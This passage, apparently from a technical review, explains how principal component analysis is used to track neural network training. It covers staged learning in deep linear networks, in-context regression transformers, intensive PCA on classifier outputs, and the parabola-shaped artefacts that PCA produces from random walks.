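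The curve a(t) is a logistic function, the same shape that Wang and colleagues fitted to the losses of individual tokens. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many growth processes produce logistic curves and a token's loss is a different quantity from a mode's strength.

### What PCA would show at each moment

Under these assumptions, the hidden layer represents each mode along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular. If the inputs have mean zero, the variance along each direction is proportional to a(t). The principal components of the hidden activity are therefore the modes, and their eigenvalues track how much of each mode the network has learned. For a network with the two modes above, the formula gives:

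| Time | Strength of strong mode (s = 3) | Strength of weak mode (s = 1) | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% (a tie) |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 98% |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 99% |
| 2.00 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 76% |
| End | 3.00 | 1.00 | 75% |

The first component's share rises to 99% and then falls to 75%, although the strong mode never weakens. Someone who plotted only the shares might think the network was losing structure late in training, when it was learning a second mode. Measures of dimensionality computed from the shares would fall and rise again for the same reason. Plotting the eigenvalues themselves avoids this mistake and also shows that the network has almost no activity at the start, when the first component's share is 50%.

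The loss curve in this example also has steps. The squared error is (3 − a₁)² + (1 − a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the current strengths of the two modes. It starts near 10, drops to about 1 when the network learns the strong mode, and then drops to 0 when it learns the weak one. The second drop is only a tenth of the total. With many modes of similar strength, the steps would overlap and the loss could look smooth, even though each eigenvalue still rose along its own S-shaped curve.

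Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against two networks that started from small random weights, without the special arrangement that keeps modes apart. One was linear, and the other used tanh, a smooth function that levels off for large inputs. Both learned the task's modes along curves close to the predicted ones, but somewhat later. They warn that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

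### Broad categories before fine ones

The theory accounts for a pattern seen in child development. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained a deep linear network to predict the properties of living things. Their smallest example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

A version with seven properties is easy to work by hand. All four things grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. If every item has its own input unit, the modes and their half-learning times (again with a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1) are:

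| What the mode represents | Strength s | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. PCA on the hidden activity would not show the earliest stage, because the first mode is identical for all four items and subtracting the mean removes it.

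To go beyond toy examples, Saxe and colleagues generated data in which properties mutate at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree. Broader distinctions had larger singular values, so the network learned them first. Plots of the hidden layer showed groups splitting into smaller groups, much as in an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network. However, the network learns strong modes, those with large singular values, before weak ones, even when the strong modes aren't the broadest distinctions. When intermediate categories such as birds and fish differed especially sharply in the data, those distinctions had the larger singular values, so the network learned them earlier.

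Individual answers can get worse during training. In the seven-property example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises from about 0 to 0.38 at t = 2.6 and then returns to 0. One of the two animals flies, and at t = 2.6 the network has learned most of what animals have in common but has barely begun to tell them apart, so it partly predicts flight for the salmon too. A network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of temporary error. The loss on one example can therefore rise for a while even as the network improves steadily overall.

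### When a few numbers predict performance

In the solvable network, the current mode strengths are enough to predict the error at every later time without the individual weights. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call such quantities summary statistics, and physicists call them order parameters. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues require these statistics to be few compared with the number of neurons. They also require that a closed set of equations, one that needs no other information about the network's state, predict how the statistics and the network's performance change over time.

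The perceptron that learns to imitate a teacher shows where such equations come from. Its two statistics are Q = w·w/D and R = w·w*/D, where w and w* are the D weights of the student and the teacher. For an input x, the student's weighted sum is h = w·x/√D and the teacher's is h* = w*·x/√D. When x consists of many independent random numbers, h and h* are approximately jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their variances and covariance determine their joint distribution. The variance of h is Q, the covariance is R, and the variance of h* never changes.

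In the simplest case the outputs are the sums themselves and the teacher's variance is 1. The average squared error on new inputs is then

Q − 2R + 1

and for gradient descent with very small steps, in suitable units of time,

dR/dt = 1 − R, dQ/dt = 2(R − Q)

Only Q and R appear on the right, so one can run the equations forward from the starting values of Q and R and predict the whole learning curve. With other output functions, the equations are more complicated but still closed.

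The same approach works for a network with a few hidden units. The statistics are its output weights, the overlaps between its hidden units' weights, and the overlaps of those weights with the weights of the teacher's units. With 1,000 inputs, 4 hidden units and 2 teacher units, 28 numbers replace 4,004 weights. Very wide networks need the similarity tables for activity and gradients instead. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that even then, the equations describe feature learning only implicitly and don't compute the features themselves.

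Researchers can compute some of these statistics from recordings. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the overlap between two hidden units' weights equals the covariance, over many inputs, between the units' weighted sums, recorded before the activation function is applied. The overlaps with the teacher are harder to obtain because they require the covariance between each hidden unit and the teacher's internal variables. A researcher who designed the task may know those variables, but nobody knows them for a task such as predicting text. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that the principal components of the training trajectory sometimes reveal the relevant directions, and say that this needs more theory.

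### Why the largest component may be irrelevant

PCA on the hidden sums uses only the overlaps among the hidden units. It doesn't use the output weights or the hidden units' overlap with the teacher, so it can't show whether a direction matters for the task.

Suppose the correct output is the first input, x₁. Hidden unit 1 carries x₁ and has an output weight of 1. Hidden unit 2 carries a second, unrelated input multiplied by 10 and has an output weight of 0. The units' variances are 1 and 100, so the first principal component explains 99% of the variance but contributes nothing to the output. If the multiplier had grown from 1 to 10 during training, the first component's share would have risen from 50% to 99% without any change in the output.

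Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind a network has by deriving every optimal solution of a linear network with one hidden layer. In general, the hidden activity is the sum of a part used for the task and a nearly arbitrary part that responds to irrelevant input features and that the output weights ignore or cancel. To illustrate this, they chose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of categories while arranging the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant. They also rearranged the hidden activity of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted labels on the training images.

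Ordinary training does not usually produce arbitrary patterns in the hidden layer, such as the elephant. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights rules out the arbitrary part of the representation, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new examples do not. Solutions with the smallest possible weights also exclude it. The solvable network is a favourable case for PCA because the small starting weights that produce clear stages also leave little irrelevant activity in the hidden layer. With larger starting weights, that activity can remain after training and dominate the first component.

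### What carries over to nonlinear networks

None of the assumptions holds exactly in a typical modern network. Real inputs are correlated, and practical starting weights are often too large for clear stages. Nonlinearity is the most serious departure, because a nonlinear network can learn from features of the data that the correlation table leaves out. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so the solution may describe its early training well. ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative sums to zero, is not approximately linear around zero. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) presents one of the first analyses of training both layers of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and it covers only a linear target function.

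Theory since 2025 has extended the idea of stages, though not the exact formula. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from small weights as two alternating steps. While the loss is flat, inactive units independently turn towards directions that correlate with the remaining error. The first to grow large enough becomes active, and the active units then jointly reduce the loss until it is flat again. The method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. For linear networks with correlated inputs, the prediction is a conjecture that simulations support. Kunin and colleagues proved that, for one especially simple linear network, their method matches gradient descent in the limit of vanishing starting weights, but there is no general proof.

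*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains the plateaus by saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. It shows that wherever a narrow network has zero gradient, a wider one has a matching point where it computes the same function. Training can slow down near such a point and then escape it, after which the wider network behaves like the narrow one with one more unit. This applies to attention heads as well as ordinary units.

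The cause of the delay between stages differs between architectures. In linear networks, the data determine the order of the stages because the strongest correlations grow fastest. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their weights, including a simplified form of attention, some units escape a saddle earlier than others because of their starting weights. The timing of a stage could then vary between random seeds even when the data are the same, so a single run would be poor evidence about the task. The account of how training moves from one saddle to the next is partly heuristic, and the same architectures train smoothly from other starting weights.

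Results for deep ReLU networks mainly cover the beginning of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how the weights first move away from zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weights is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice any other. One singular direction therefore begins to dominate the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the rest of training, especially in deeper networks, an open problem.

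Some experiments suggest that the linear theory can work even where its assumptions don't hold. *Position* (2025) reports that its S-shaped curves, calibrated only on the first skill that a two-layer ReLU network learned, also matched the times at which later skills emerged. The task was an artificial mixture of puzzles that appeared with different frequencies, and the network learned the frequent ones first.

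The activation function also affects how much a representation reflects the inputs and how much it reflects the targets. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, asked whether a network represents a concept along the same direction in different contexts, for example whether the same direction separates squares from circles when the shapes are red and when they are blue. Networks with erf, a smooth S-shaped function, roughly followed the linear theory. In ReLU networks, the result depended more on how the inputs were arranged and less on the targets. A prominent direction in a ReLU layer may therefore reflect the arrangement of the inputs more than the task.

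Yang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, both activation functions make concept directions less consistent than they were in the weighted sums. They found signs of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Recording a layer before its activation function can therefore give different results from recording it after, even at the same checkpoint.

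## Following a model's outputs through training with PCA

A researcher who records a network's outputs doesn't have to choose a layer or decide whether to record before or after the activation function. Outputs, unlike hidden units, also correspond across separately trained networks, so one PCA can cover many training runs.

### From checkpoints to a curve

To apply trajectory PCA to outputs, a researcher runs the network on the same set of inputs at every checkpoint. The outputs from each checkpoint are concatenated to form one row of a table. The researcher then centres the table, runs PCA, and plots each checkpoint's scores on the first two or three components. Connecting the points in training order gives a curve. With several runs, PCA on the pooled checkpoints puts every curve on the same axes.

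A network with two outputs is enough to show how to read such a curve. Suppose it learns in two stages, like the solvable network with a strong and a weak mode, and a researcher saves three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Outputs | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | −2.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 0.92 | −0.51 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 1.10 | 0.48 |

The first component explains 93% of the variance. On a plot, the curve runs far to the right, then turns sharply upwards at the end of the first stage. The score on PC2 falls before it rises, although neither output ever falls. PC2 gives the second output a weight of 0.98 and the first a weight of −0.18, so growth in the first output lowers the score. A reversal in a component's score therefore does not prove that the network has unlearned something.

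The rows can hold the loss on each example instead of the outputs. Losses are convenient for language models, whose output for a single token is a list of thousands of probabilities. But losses discard information. If the correct answer is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 have the same squared error, so PCA on the losses cannot tell them apart.

### From proteins to language models

The method comes from molecular biology. In 1993 Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen applied PCA to simulations of proteins, an approach they called essential dynamics. Each row of the data held the positions of a protein's atoms at one moment. A few components captured the large, coordinated motions, and the rest contained mostly small jitter.

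In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues applied this method to transformers while studying in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier tokens in its input to better predict later ones without changing its weights. A common score for this ability is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. In their models, the ability improved abruptly at the same time as the formation of induction heads, which are components that continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, an induction head responds to the next "Harry" by attending to the token that followed the first one, which makes "Potter" more likely.

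Olsson and colleagues ran PCA on their models' losses on individual tokens. The curves tracing each model through training pivoted during the same stretch in which in-context learning improved. The only exception was a model with one layer, in which induction heads cannot form and in-context learning does not improve. That exception makes the result more convincing, because if PCA produced a pivot in any training run, one should have appeared there too. However, the two measurements are not fully independent, because the team identified the stretch of training from the in-context learning score, which is also calculated from losses on individual tokens.

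### Turning points as evidence of stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, note that the same pivot appeared in models with up to 13 billion weights. They wanted to know whether the geometry of such curves could help divide training into stages. They trained a two-layer language model of about 3 million weights and a transformer of about 50,000 weights, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. For each, they ran PCA on the outputs, smoothed the curves and kept three components, which together explained 78% of the variance.

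They then looked for two geometric features. At a cusp, the curve's first and second derivatives are both zero, so the curve pauses and may turn suddenly. At a vertex, the curve follows a circle unusually closely. One of their examples is the parabola (t, 1 − t²), which at t = 0 touches a circle of radius ½ centred on (0, ½). The squared distance from that centre is

t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴

At t = 0.1 it differs from ¼ by only 0.0001, so the parabola is almost indistinguishable from the circle near its peak. Hoogland and colleagues used the term "form" for a point in the space of possible outputs that the model's behaviour briefly seems to orbit. They identified a form when a cusp or a vertex occurred at the same moment in all three pairwise plots of the components and the centres of the circles were consistent with a single point.

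They set the boundaries between stages with a different tool, the local learning coefficient (LLC). It measures, roughly, how complex a network is, based on how freely its weights can change without raising the loss. Plateaus in the LLC marked the boundaries, and the forms served as a check:

| Model | Boundary from the LLC (training step) | Matching form (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none |
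| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | none |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | none |

The regression model had a fourth form at step 168,900, well inside a stage, which they took as a hint of a further subdivision. The language model's two matches are close, but half of its stage boundaries have no matching form. We can't tell how much the matches mean without knowing how often smoothed curves contain forms by chance.

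Other measurements support the stages better. Before step 900, the language model learned which tokens tend to follow one another. It then learned common sequences of three or four tokens. The two parts of the induction mechanism developed in the third and fourth stages. The regression model first learned to answer zero regardless of the examples, which is the best strategy for a model that ignores them, and then learned to use them.

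A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, finds the same stage boundaries using the LLC alone, without essential dynamics. The division into stages never depended on PCA, so this change doesn't weaken it, but it leaves little support for forms as a general tool.

### Models that generalise first and memorise later

Trajectory PCA is easier to evaluate when the strategies a model might learn are known exactly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, t. The model receives a sequence of 16 examples, each made up of an input x, also eight numbers, and an answer y. The answer is t·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.125. The model predicts each answer from its input and the earlier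 examples.

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million weights, to study the effect of task diversity M, the number of different tasks in the training data. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model had an unlimited supply of new tasks. All the models started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps. The sets of tasks were nested, so every set included the first task, and its sequences could be used to compare the models fairly.

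There are two natural ways to estimate t from the examples seen so far. Ridge regression assumes only that tasks come from a bell-shaped distribution around zero. With earlier inputs as the rows of X and their answers in Y, its estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

The alternative is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, which assumes that the task must be one of the M training tasks. It takes a weighted average of them,

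t̂ = Σ w_m t_m / Σ w_m, with w_m = exp(−E_m / 2σ²)

where E_m is the sum of squared errors that task m makes on the earlier examples. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight.

An example with one number per task shows how ridge and dMMSE differ. Suppose the training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge estimates t as 0.8/1.125 ≈ 0.71. The dMMSE weights are about 0.85 for t = 1 and 0.000002 for t = −1, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. For the next input, x = 2, ridge predicts 1.42 and dMMSE predicts 2.00. If the task is one of the training tasks, dMMSE is right. If it is a new task with t = 0.8, ridge is closer to the expected answer of 1.6. With more examples from this new task, ridge's estimate of t would approach 0.8, while dMMSE's would stay at 1.

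For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, so a model gains by memorising them. As M grows, the two predictors become more alike and the gain shrinks.

Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints from each run and recorded each checkpoint's predictions for 512 sequences of the first task. The resulting table has 52,872 rows, one per checkpoint across all runs, and 8,192 columns, one per prediction. They fitted a single PCA to the whole table and added ridge and dMMSE to the plot afterwards, so these two predictors did not influence the axes.

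The first component tracked the loss on the first task, and thus how far training had progressed. The second tracked the difference between ridge and dMMSE. The curves changed systematically with M, as did the loss on sequences from newly drawn tasks:

| Task diversity M | Loss on new tasks during training | Path of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | lowest almost at the start | straight to dMMSE |
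| 6 and 8 | dips partway, then rises | to dMMSE, slightly deflected |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards ridge's level, then rises | towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | falls, then partly rises | ends between the two |
| 362 and above | falls and stays low | straight to ridge |

At intermediate diversity, the models first learned a general method and later replaced it with one specialised to their training tasks. Earlier researchers had already seen the loss on new tasks rise. PCA also shows that the models' behaviour on a familiar task moves towards ridge before it moves to the specialised method, and that this tendency to move towards ridge strengthens steadily as M grows.

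The two plotted components explain only 27.5% of the variance, so two models could lie close together in the plot and still differ considerably along the other components. Carroll and colleagues therefore also used all the outputs to measure each model's distance from both predictors. These distances confirmed which models ended near ridge and which ended near dMMSE.

The loadings also support this interpretation of the second component. Each column of the table belongs to one of the 16 positions in a sequence, so one can average the size of the loadings at each position. Positions 3, 4 and 5 contributed most to the second component. These positions have only two to four earlier examples, too few to determine the eight unknown numbers in t, so predictions depend on assumptions about which tasks are likely. Ridge and dMMSE disagree most at these positions. Positions late in the sequence have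 enough earlier examples for both to give similar answers, and they contributed mainly to the fourth component. A study that recorded only the last prediction in each sequence could have missed the detour.

### How far the result depends on the recording

Carroll and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1, 4, 16 and 128 input sequences. With 16 or more, the curves were fairly stable and resembled those from the full 512. Three smaller architectures also gave very similar curves.

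The timing of the checkpoints mattered more. The main analysis combined checkpoints taken every 100 steps with checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, which are close together early in training and farther apart later. Using only the logarithmic checkpoints gave similar results, but using evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different results.

The likely reason is that the two spacings give early training different weight. For all models with M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum within the first 14,700 steps, or about a tenth of training. That period supplies only a tenth of the rows when checkpoints are evenly spaced, but roughly three-quarters when they are logarithmically spaced. Neither spacing is the correct one, so if a study reports only one, readers can't tell whether its leading components would also appear with another.

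The shape of a curve is also weak evidence by itself, because PCA turns even random walks into regular curves, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the detour as real, because the turning points of the second component coincide with the minimum of the loss on new tasks. They computed that loss without PCA and on different sequences.

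### Why a model might take the detour

If dMMSE is more accurate on the training data, it is puzzling that models approach ridge at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training. They borrow it from a theory of Bayesian inference in which, after n data points, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·ln n

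where ℓ is its average loss and λ its LLC. The first term grows faster than the second, so simplicity counts for more at first and accuracy wins in the end. Suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge but an LLC 20 higher. At n = 1,000 its advantage in loss is worth 10 and its extra complexity costs 138, so ridge wins. The two balance at about n = 20,000, and after that dMMSE wins.

Estimates from the trained models partly support this account. Among models that ended near dMMSE, the LLC rose with M and overtook that of ridge at about the diversity where the detour began. But it stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which the team did not expect. A bigger problem is that models with M of 362 or more never left ridge, although the theory predicts that every model with finite M eventually will. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, or needed more training. Or gradient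 descent may not follow the Bayesian rule, which describes a different procedure.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found similar transitions in regression and in two other settings, classification and guessing the contents of urns. Because they knew both candidate strategies in advance, they didn't need PCA. They compared the model's distance from the generalising predictor, d(h, G), with its distance from the memorising one, d(h, M):

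r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

This measure is −1 when a model matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising predictor. When the candidate predictors are known, it is easier to interpret than a principal component. PCA is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, although Carroll and colleagues still needed the two predictors to interpret their second component.

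### Intensive PCA: comparing probabilities

Ordinary PCA compares outputs by the straight-line distance between them. This suits regression, but a classifier outputs probabilities, for which straight-line distance can be misleading. For example, if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the distance is tiny but the loss doubles. Intensive PCA (InPCA) instead uses a distance designed for probabilities.

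Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, used the Bhattacharyya distance. For two models u and v that assign probabilities to C labels on each of N images, it is

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pᵤ(c) · pᵥ(c))

where the inner sum runs over the labels for image n. If the models agree completely, each inner sum is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance from a model to the correct labels is half of its usual classification loss. For an image with two possible labels and a model that gives each a probability of 0.5, it is −ln √0.5 ≈ 0.35, and the loss is 0.69.

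InPCA first computes this distance for every pair of models and puts the results in a matrix D. It then centres the matrix by computing W = −½LDL, where multiplying by L on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. Finally, it finds the eigenvectors of W and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, which gives every model its coordinates. If D held squared straight-line distances, this procedure would reproduce ordinary PCA.

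With the Bhattacharyya distance, some eigenvalues can be negative. Differences along those coordinates have to be subtracted:

d(u, v) = (sum of squared differences on positive coordinates) − (sum of squared differences on negative coordinates)

Two models can therefore look far apart in the plot when they are actually close. The second coordinate in the main plot by Mao and colleagues has this effect. Some well-trained models appear more than 4 units from the correct labels, although their true distance is below 0.2.

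Other distances avoid negative eigenvalues. The Hellinger distance does so because it is proportional to the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) used it in *Density Estimation with LLMs* to follow language models' predictions as the models read more numbers, rather than over training. Two dimensions captured about 90% of the variance. Mao and colleagues chose not to use the Hellinger distance because, for the joint predictions on many thousands of images, it is close to its maximum for almost any two models.

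### Many architectures, similar paths

Mao and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The configurations differed in architecture, size, optimisation rule, other training settings and random starting weights. With about 70 checkpoints per run, they had 151,407 models to compare. They represented each model by its predicted probabilities on the 50,000 training images. Each image has nine independent probabilities, so each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

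Three InPCA dimensions captured 76% of what they call stress, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. On ImageNet, with 792 models, three dimensions captured 84%. For predictions on CIFAR-10 test images, the figure was 63%. These percentages are not shares of variance, because explained stress is computed from squared eigenvalues:

1 − √(sum of λ² for the omitted dimensions / sum of λ² for all dimensions)

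Squaring makes small eigenvalues count for very little. Suppose one dimension has an eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. The first explains 50% of the variance but 90% of the stress. So the 76% here doesn't show that the process is simpler than the one in the regression experiment, where the figure was 27.5%.

Networks learn at different speeds, so the team gave every checkpoint a progress value between 0 and 1 before comparing paths. They took the shortest route from "ignorance", where every label is equally likely, to the correct labels, and measured how far along it the point nearest the checkpoint lay. They then averaged the distance between two runs at equal progress. Runs differed most by architecture, then by optimisation method, while different random starting weights made little difference. A larger residual network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one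 but advanced further with each update.

Some of this similarity is expected because the paths have similar endpoints. Networks usually start near ignorance, and all those that fit the training images end near the correct labels. The middle of the path is more informative. The shortest route would improve every image's prediction at the same rate, and no group of networks followed it closely. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks learn easy images before confusing ones, which would make their paths curve in a similar way. The researchers also trained some networks on random labels first, so that they started far from ignorance, and these networks soon joined the usual path.

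About 1,500 of the models lay away from the main group and made as many errors as random guessing, although more than half of the networks they came from eventually fitted every training image. The architectures differed more from one another on test images than on training images, and networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. Coordinates computed from just 50 training images preserved most of the distances among models.

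Mao and colleagues conclude that the optimisation problem in deep learning is inherently low-dimensional. Their evidence concerns predictions, which could follow a simple path even if the weights follow a complicated one.

### Similar outputs, different mechanisms

Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, and vision transformers, which use attention, process images very differently. If their outputs still follow similar paths during training, we can't tell from the path which computation produced it. This is also true when the outputs match a single known strategy, such as ridge regression. A program can compute ridge regression by inverting a matrix or by making many small corrections to a first guess. With enough corrections the predictions are the same, so a path that ends at those predictions is consistent with either method.

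It is also uncertain whether a model that arrives there uses ridge regression at all. Carroll and colleagues ran their PCA on sequences from one familiar task, and they say it is unclear whether their transformers match either predictor on all possible inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training with a weighted average of the two predictors and three fitted parameters, without using the networks' weights. This strengthens the account of behaviour, but it doesn't show that a transformer contains two separate predictors and averages them.

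Internal changes can also precede any change in the outputs. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the attention heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to exchange information through shared directions in the second stage of training. This had no measurable effect yet on the model's outputs or attention patterns, so PCA on the outputs could not have detected it.

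## Curves and turning points that PCA produces from smooth paths

Trajectory PCA can also use the weights, which may change before the outputs do. The plots often show a clean arc with a turning point, and a few components usually explain most of the variance. A path made of random steps has both features, so the turning point need not mark an event in training, and the small number of components need not mean that learning is simple.

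### A random walk in many dimensions

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks with independent steps that average zero, in spaces with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so each step is nearly perpendicular to all the others. All these walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and PCA gives nearly the same picture every time.

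A walk with two perpendicular steps of length 1, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), already shows the pattern. Its scores are −0.71, 0 and 0.71 on PC1 and −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24 on PC2. PC1 explains 75% of the variance, and the curve turns at the middle checkpoint. A network that learned one output and then another could follow the same path, so the plot alone isn't enough to distinguish two stages of learning from two random steps.

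In a longer walk with steps of length 1, each step's dot product with itself is 1 and with any other step is about 0. The dot product of two positions, x_s and x_t, is therefore roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. PCA can be computed from these dot products alone. After centring, the table of dot products between checkpoints has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix of the weights, apart from a constant factor, and its eigenvectors give the checkpoints' scores.

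The eigenvectors are easier to find from the inverse of this table, which shares them. Away from its edges, the inverse has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere. It is nearly circulant, meaning that each row is the row above moved one place along. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, as one can check by applying a row to cos(ωt):

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) · cos(ωt)

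The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector. A strictly circulant matrix would describe a walk that ends where it began, and would allow only whole cycles. The ends of an ordinary walk are free, so half-cycles fit too, and the frequencies for n steps are ω = πk/n with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inverting the constant gives the eigenvalues of the original table:

λ_k = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n² / (π²k²)

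The variances therefore fall as 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the share of component k is

6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, which involves no learning, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the first two explain 76%. Twelve components are enough for 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with these predictions. The result also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

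### Why the curve turns halfway

The score on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. Write θ for πt/n, which runs from 0 to π over the walk. Leaving the heights of the waves aside, a plot of the second component against the first has the coordinates x = cos θ and y = cos 2θ. The double-angle formula, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, turns these into

y = 2x² − 1

This is a parabola, one of the Lissajous curves produced by plotting one wave against another. Its lowest point is at x = 0, where θ = π/2 and t = n/2, so the curve turns halfway through the walk.

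The turn comes halfway through whatever part of the walk is analyzed, even though nothing changes there. In a walk of 10,000 steps it comes at step 5,000, but if a researcher discards everything after step 6,000 and runs PCA again, the turn moves to step 3,000. Plotting the third component against the first gives the curve y = 4x³ − 3x, which adds turning points one third and two thirds of the way through. Someone looking for stages in the first three components could therefore find boundaries at one third, one half and two thirds of the walk, even though it has no stages.

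### Drift, bowls and real training runs

Training differs from a pure random walk because gradients push the weights in consistent directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if every step of a long random walk includes the same small drift, the first component aligns with the drift, and the other components resemble those of a walk without drift.

A small drift is enough to raise the first component's share of the variance substantially, because steps in one direction add up while random steps partly cancel. If the drift in each step is m times as long as the random part, then over n steps it contributes about m²n/2 times as much variance as the randomness does. With 1,000 steps and a drift of 5%, this ratio is 1.25, and the first component's share rises from 61% to about 82%. A drift of 10% raises it to about 93%. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also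 shifts variance towards the leading components in walks of limited length.

Late in training, the loss pulls the weights towards a minimum while the randomness of the batches knocks them about. A simple model of this is a random walk in a quadratic bowl:

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

where α is the strength of the pull. A walk that starts at the minimum first behaves like an ordinary random walk. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the random steps, and the weights then wander around a sphere centred on the minimum. For α = 0.01 this takes about 50 steps, and the sphere has a radius of about 7 steps. In a space of very many dimensions the walk practically never returns to the centre. As it continues, the variance spreads more evenly over the components and the clean curves break up.

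Real bowls are steep in some directions and shallow in others. The walk travels farthest in the shallow directions, so these eventually dominate the leading components, even though the loss constrains the weights least along them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these models with two real training runs. In the first, a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, the variance was concentrated in the leading components at first and spread more evenly later, as it would in a bowl. In the second, ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, was trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Its variances matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's was too large, especially near the end, which suggests drift. In the middle of training, its curves were almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from a small outward bend at the ends of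 the parabola.

This ResNet reached 71% accuracy on held-out images, so it had learned. A path that resembles a random walk is therefore not evidence that training is aimless, because the curves look much the same either way.

### Smooth signals and signals shifted in time

The same waves appear in other kinds of data. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn described them as phantom oscillations, which PCA produces even though the data contain no oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) summarises how to recognise them: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance.

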